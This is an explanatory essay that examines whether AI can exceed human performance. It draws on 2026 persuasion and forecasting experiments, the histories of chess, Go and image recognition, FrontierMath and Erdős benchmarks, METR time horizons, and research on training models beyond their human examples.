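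Sotala thinks AI could raise the estimate again. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas a computer model can include thousands of variables. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, which suggests that a domain can become predictable when forecasters improve. Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction do little to limit how capable AI can become. This is most convincing for contests, where a player can win by reacting better than the opponent without foreseeing everything. It is less convincing for tasks like forecasting next month's weather, where reacting better doesn't improve the forecast.

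### The claim that people are near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case that there is little room above human performance in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, but think few real tasks expose human limitations so badly. In many others, they argue, trained people are already close to the minimum possible error. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

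This claim is valuable because later evidence can count against it. It also has some intuitive support. A reader of the authors' newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, points out that people notice when someone is trying to thwart their goals and adjust, so a persuader faces people whose responses keep changing. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* similarly argues that warnings of attacks will remain uncertain even with artificial general intelligence.

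### Persuasion in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

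The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. After they lost, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
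|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The best of the 275 people tested individually in the first two experiments scored an estimated 4 points below the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

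In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed against AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

The advantage came largely from speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and this number closely tracked persuasiveness across the groups. The claims didn't have to be true, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were false.

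These results show that trained people are not near the best possible performance in a text conversation with a stranger. The AI was no better per word than a well-prepared debater, which one could take as partial support for Narayanan and Kapoor. But outside an experiment, an AI system doesn't have to type at human speed.

The experiments are weaker evidence against the narrower prediction, because supporting a policy isn't acting against one's interests, and giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is at most a very mild case of it. The human persuaders also had no automated tools during the conversations and couldn't paste in prepared text. People may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them. The effects also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen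 from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Forecasting in 2026

AI and human performance are closer in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports Metaculus's quarterly comparisons of bots with professional forecasters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The bots trailed in all four quarters, scoring −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero would mean equality. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still had the professionals ahead but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

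By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. If the best of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it.

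The human predictions used in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about teams is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also about teams.

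Another objection is that AI may copy the markets. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Both may be near the limit of what anyone could know, or they may just stay close to the price.

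On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

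The cup is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and the questions covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of those startups, had already described success in such tournaments as more like "exhibition results". But he thinks AI is now close to human performance and has room to improve. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, but it still fails to read some web pages that any person can open. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* is more confident in AI on ordinary questions, but reports that experts still put it behind top superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

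Parity with people can't settle the dispute, because both sides should expect AI to reach it at some point. If people are near the ceiling, AI will stall after catching up with them; otherwise it will keep improving. The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, and a clear AI lead over well-equipped teams would be much stronger evidence of room above human performance than anything so far.

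*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That goes too far for forecasting, where the results have raised estimates of what machines can do but haven't shown that they can meaningfully beat the best people. The broad version of the persuasion prediction has failed in at least one important setting. In a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say its core is a causal account of how AI affects society, not any specific impact. They weren't replying to the 2026 results, but this means they could give up both predictions and keep most of the thesis.

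### What a small edge is worth

Even a ceiling just above the human level could leave room for something important. Suppose a trader wins 52% of her even-money bets and stakes 4% of her money each time. In a typical run of 100 bets she wins 52 and loses 48, which multiplies her money by

1.04^52 × 0.96^48 ≈ 1.083

She gains about 8%, and most observers couldn't tell her from someone who had been lucky. After 1,000 bets, £100 has typically grown to about £220, and after 10,000, to nearly £300,000. A person would struggle to research 10,000 bets, but a program can run many copies of itself at once to do the research.

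The few real results are hard to interpret. FutureSearch, another forecasting startup, reported a modest 6% gain since June on an initial $100,000 in the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, almost sixteen doublings. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of many traders usually include some very lucky ones.

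The calculation also assumes that the trader's edge stays the same. Traders profit from other people's mistakes, which become rarer as better forecasters arrive and move the prices. Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon and leave little for ordinary investors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The AI systems would then also make less profit from trading against each other.

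## The record of machines passing the human range

On most tasks where somebody has kept score, machines haven't slowed down and then stalled as they approached the human level. We would expect them to if that level were a natural barrier. The record starts with board games in the 1950s and by the end of 2026 includes research mathematics. Parts of it are weaker than they look, because some of the scores came from faulty tests or from comparisons with very few people.

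### Checkers, chess and Go

Checkers programs took about 38 years to go from beating beginners to playing at champion level. Christopher Strachey's program first ran in 1951, and by about 1956 Arthur Samuel had one that could apparently beat beginners. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the top human level in 1994. That year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title, though it never beat Tinsley in a completed match.

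In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position in checkers. Nobody can beat a program that plays this way, so in one sense progress at the game stopped there. The game itself sets that limit, which is some way above the level of Marion Tinsley, the former human world champion.

The chess record is better because players have ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program was rated about 800, roughly a beginner's level. The number comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to have given a source for it.

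Most people say machines passed the best human chess players in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but one short match can't establish which player is stronger overall. AI Impacts prefers 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's peak of 2,851 and the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the date at 2005, with a program that ran on an ordinary desktop processor. The same paper gives a rating of 1,631 for the best program on the Swedish list in 1984. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3,558.

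| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 | 1,631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1,631 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2,902 | 3,558 | 47 |

Programs gained points a little more slowly after 2006 than in the 22 years before, but faster than their average of 43 points a year since 1957. Nobody could guess from the programs' ratings alone how highly the best humans were rated.

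By the Elo formula, Rybka in 2006 would have scored about 57 points in 100 games against Kasparov at his peak. Carlsen at his peak would have scored about two points in 100 games against the best program of 2020, though its rating came mostly from games against other programs.

Faster computers explain only part of the improvement in chess programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares old and new versions of the program Stockfish and attributes 30–50% of the gain to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. Programmers kept finding better algorithms after 2006, when they had no stronger human players to imitate.

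Machines took longer to pass the human range at Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that Albert Zobrist wrote the first program in 1968 and that programs could beat beginners by 1987. Thirty years later, in May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. Progress just above the human level was then very fast. By October, DeepMind had a new version that had learned only by playing itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under the Elo formula, that result corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points, gained in five months.

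These histories also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's picture of a machine that passes the village idiot and Einstein in quick succession. Machines took between 30 and 50 years to go from novice to champion at each game. The human range in board games is wide, but the top of it was no harder for machines to pass than the middle.

### Photographs, eye scans and StarCraft

Image recognition went much faster, taking three years to get from untrained to trained human level. In the best-known test on the ImageNet photographs, a system makes five guesses about each picture and is right if any of them is correct. Five untrained people who tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) got between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 84.7%. In 2015 another network got 95.5%, slightly higher than the 94.9% of the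 best trained human.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures. With a sample of that size, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 0.6 points in either direction, which is as large as the machine's lead. Progress slowed after 2015, as it would if there were a barrier, but a system that is already right 95.5% of the time has little left to gain on this test.

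Better labels may even reverse the 2015 result. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* cites a later study in which researchers accepted more than one label for a picture and separated objects from living things. The median human then scored 99% and the best model 95%. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) also reported that people still outperformed these models in real applications. The 2015 result shows that a machine could match a trained person on one test, but not that it could see as well as people do.

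The detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, comes closest to the pattern that a barrier would produce. Doctors and programs examine pictures of the back of the eye. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes they catch, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes they correctly pass. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, gives these figures:

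| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Program from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program from 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google's program, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The first program was already close to the experts, but it took another twenty years for one to match them. Most of the programs in between reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. Google then matched the experts using the same family of methods that had won the ImageNet competition, so the delay probably had more to do with technique than with the human level itself.

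The scoring also hides any large lead a program might have over the experts. Researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the pooled opinion of several experts, so a program that saw signs of disease they had all missed would lose marks.

StarCraft, a fast strategy game, is a doubtful case of machines passing the human range. Programmers could probably write a bot that beat new players when the game came out in 1998. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional. A table by Korzekwa (2020) marks this win as the superhuman level, but MaNa had placed about 13th on that year's championship circuit, and the accompanying text supports only "a broadly high professional level". The comparison also depends on whether the machine may issue commands faster than human hands can.

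### From school arithmetic to research mathematics

About five years before its recent successes in mathematics, OpenAI trained a model on thousands of basic word problems. The model scored 55% on a test where a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, and the researchers were delighted. In 2023 OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, which was still lower than many teenagers' scores.

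In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35, enough for gold, though some human contestants got full marks. At the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Neither contest can measure ability above its maximum score, and the olympiad's contestants are still at school.

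Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath partly because contest problems were becoming too easy. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43 problems in a corrected set, a score of 97.6%.

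OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Its models still scored higher on the problems that Epoch kept back, which suggests that they had not learned the answers. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%.

The correction is a bigger problem for measuring the trend. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the old set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If errors were equally common in Tier 4, and each one made a problem impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old set would have been about 58%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would be about two-thirds of that. Even on this pessimistic assumption, scores rose from about two-thirds of the possible maximum to nearly all of it within a few months.

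Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems, reports that high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems intended only for top experts. In mathematics, machines went from slightly below the level of schoolchildren to the research frontier in about five years, a tenth of the time chess programs took to cross the human range in chess.

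### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests a different kind of ability. The player gets a small abstract game with no instructions and has to discover its rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50%.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model has and what it remembers between requests. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The other harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

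ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, because every company's model gets the same harness. That seems right for ranking models, but there is a decent case for using the higher score to compare a machine with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. With the second harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Its main difficulty under the standard harness was apparently keeping track of what it had learned rather than working out the games.

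With the second harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public without regard to their skill at puzzles, and the baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. So Astra beat a typical successful player, but not necessarily the best one. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

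### How long a task a machine can finish

METR's measure of AI, the length of the tasks it can complete, has no built-in maximum. Skilled people do each task first, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^b

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, P is the model's chance of success, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

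| Model | Release or test date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR estimated that the doubling time had been 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months. These differences matter a great deal to a forecast because, over a year, a horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and less than fourfold if it doubles every 196 days. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

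METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has too few long ones. New long tasks are expensive because a skilled person has to spend days on each. The lower bound for Mythos Preview therefore can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

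Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. The accountant wouldn't keep an assistant who got half of the tax returns wrong. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that b is about 0.58. If the curve held for much shorter tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That is too far from the data to trust the curve, but it shows how a system with a long horizon can still need constant checking.

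Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the time horizon grew from a few minutes of skilled work to at least two working days, and METR ran out of suitable tasks before it found a plateau. This is relevant to the accountant's expectation that progress will level off, but it can't show a machine passing human level, because no point on the time horizon marks that level.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has complained that most evidence about AI in mathematics doesn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often don't disclose what an attempt cost or how much human experts helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

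*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test designed to answer most of these complaints. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and these became 68 conjectures. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time.

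GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other leading models resolved none. Astra resolved three more in further attempts with bigger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Of these, 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing.

One of the extra results settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number in a set with this property can be. Doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest is 2^(n−1), and he conjectured that no set could beat this by more than some fixed factor. Astra found that a set with enough members can beat doubling by any factor. Two of its four attempts succeeded, at a cost of $405 and $1,384.

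The test measures how far a machine can get beyond existing knowledge, on a small budget and without help, so it can't rank machines against mathematicians. Sceptics could reasonably quote the 3% score against anyone who says that AI has solved mathematics. But the score isn't strong evidence that machines remain far below the human level, because people had solved none of these 68 conjectures, in many cases after decades of work. Comparing the 3% with that zero is unfair to people, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve, and the 565 solved problems on his website don't count in their favour.

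Formal proof adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, about distances between points, which an OpenAI model resolved in May. The argument took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could have a correct idea and spend its $300 before it finished writing the formal proof.

The two-in-68 figure was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, counting solutions from any source, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. That total isn't comparable with Astra's score, because OpenAI wasn't working within Epoch's limits.

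### Leaks, faulty tests and unchecked proofs

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that a test can contain faulty problems and that a model may have seen the answers during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, describes what may be a similar case in computer security. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without flaws that were already public. According to the post, Astra also came last in OpenAI's own comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

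Open problems avoid most of this because nobody has the answers, but somebody has to check the solutions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The proof is 1,147 pages long and OpenAI hasn't released it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, but says it first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026)). Until others can read the proof, it should count for little as evidence of what machines can do.

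OpenAI did release a Lean version of its September solution to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that this version doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, so the proof that mathematicians read there isn't the one the computer checked. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

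The most famous claim has been checked more thoroughly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

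The implications for how machines compare with people are less clear. Alpöge is an expert, and the report doesn't state how much of the work was his. A second mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. If his proof is correct, a person solved the problem at about the same time.

### Tasks that nobody can score

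AI Impacts' list of games and tests has a selection effect, because researchers write histories of how machines reached the human level mainly for tasks where machines did reach it. A task on which progress had stalled halfway up the human range would be a better test of the barrier but less likely to appear on the list. This objection applies less to the mathematics results, because Epoch published its test problems when the best models were failing nearly all of them.

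Another kind of selection is harder to avoid, because AI companies can most easily train models in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and researchers find it easiest to write tests for the same subjects. Progress in mathematics and programming may therefore be a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Understanding AI suggests that we may end up with models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Even closely related skills don't always improve together. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability in September but scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

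The scores support a fairly firm conclusion that machines haven't generally slowed down at the human level on tasks with a clear measure and room to score above the best people. In several cases they went well past it. That counts against a barrier at that level, but not against a higher one. It doesn't establish general superhuman ability, because much of what people do at work has never been part of any test. For example, an accountant has to notice that a client is hiding something and decide whether to raise it.

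The same gap exists inside mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to discover what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them. Erdős was celebrated for his questions as much as for his theorems, but a model could resolve all 68 of his conjectures without coming up with any of its own.

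## Experiments in training systems beyond their human examples

The accountant believes that a machine that learned from people can at best equal them. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov isn't a counterexample, because it won mainly by searching through moves rather than by imitating people.

She is right about a machine that only imitates. If it copied weak chess players perfectly, it would blunder as often as they do. But researchers have found ways for a system to average out the mistakes in its human examples, learn from the results of its own play, and search for answers that a computer can check.

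### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at reduced strength, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

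The first model reached a rating of about 1,450 and the second about 1,500. Lichess uses a rating system closely related to Elo's. By the Elo formula, the first model's 450-point lead over the best players it had learned from means it should score about 93 points in 100 games against them.

The models played this well only at a low sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability. Before picking one, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that in some position 60% of players make a good move, 30% make a poor one and 10% blunder. At τ = 1, the model makes each move as often as the players did. At τ = 0.5, the percentages become 78, 20 and 2, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, the model practically always makes the good move.

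Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of τ = 1 if all the teachers contribute equally in every position. Its expected result is then the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best teacher's. A very low temperature works more like a majority vote.

The benefit of voting is easy to calculate. Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that exactly m of them are right is

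C(9, m) × 0.6^m × 0.4^(9−m)

where C(9, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from nine. Adding the results for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives 0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.733, so the majority is right 73% of the time. With 99 voters it would be right about 98% of the time. But if the nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, just like each of them. And if each is right only 40% of the time, an independent vote makes things worse, and the majority is right 27% of the time.

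Weak chess players often play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, which makes chess well suited to voting. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its examples weren't varied enough. They found that moves in common positions varied less when the data included stronger players. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1,500 and 2,000.

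Averaging got the models to about 1,500, still far below the best humans. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. But the experiment does refute the accountant's general rule, since two of the models learned only from people and outperformed everyone they learned from.

### Combining what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested averaging on facts instead of moves. They created a fictional world, so that their language model couldn't already know anything about it, and simulated experts to write training texts about it. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. This was possible because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the same right answer while the other 80 gave many different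 wrong ones.

Real people often make the same mistakes. For example, many believe that if a pay rise takes them into a higher tax band, they will pay the higher rate on all their income. A vote among the general public could easily produce the wrong answer. But accountants write about tax more than most people do, so a model trained on text may still learn the right one. Abreu and colleagues simulated this with experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model could be highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts.

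A model might also connect facts that no single expert knows all of. One expert may know which town a person comes from, and another which river runs through that town. Abreu and colleagues tested models on questions that required two such facts. They conclude that a model can surpass its sources only if those sources are varied enough.

This helps to explain how a chatbot can hold more knowledge of law, chemistry and history than anyone who contributed to its training data. But somebody already knew almost all of it. To go well beyond what people collectively know, a system also needs information from another source.

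### Learning from the results of play

In Go, that information can come from who wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It began with a neural network that played at random. In each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search then used these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, and usually found a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates more closely matched the search's move choices and the final result of the game. The improved network then guided a better search in the next round of games.

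Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human experts' games. This network was stronger than the self-taught program at first, but lost to it within the first 24 hours of training, even though it remained better at predicting what professionals would play.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had trained for several months, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger after 36 hours. Its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee came after 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days, and its final ratings were:

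| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | No | 3,055 |

Part of AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee came from changes to the network's design, which Silver and colleagues found in a separate test to be worth about 1,200 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero, but also had human games and some hand-chosen information about the board. AlphaGo Zero was still 327 points stronger.

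The last row of the table helps explain how a program can teach itself. With search, AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 points stronger than its network alone. The network therefore always had a much better player to learn from, which was the same network using search.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and eventually chose variations that were new to them instead. It was slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that human beginners learn early. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (2017) reports that a more general version of the method, AlphaZero, reached superhuman level within 24 hours, starting from the rules alone.

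But Go has advantages for training that most work lacks. The rules determine exactly who has won, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. There is no way for a machine to practise a whole career in accounting anywhere near that many times.

### Searching for answers a computer can check

Mathematics and programming have some of the same advantages, because a computer can check a formal proof or run tests on a program. Lean could therefore confirm GPT-6 Astra's answer to Erdős's question from 1931, even though nobody had known the answer.

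A checker makes it worthwhile to try many times. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Without a checker, the user would have 100 attempted proofs and no easy way to tell which, if any, were right.

Developers can also use the checker for training, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version of the method then calculates how much better or worse each attempt was than the rest of its group:

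A = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of rewards)

If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones and less likely to produce attempts like the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This raises the question of whether such training can teach a model anything it couldn't already do.

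### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over a set of problems gives the share that the model can be expected to solve within k attempts.

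A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. For example, a model might solve one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. If training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. These are their results for a model with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, on competition mathematics problems that weren't in its training set:

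| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
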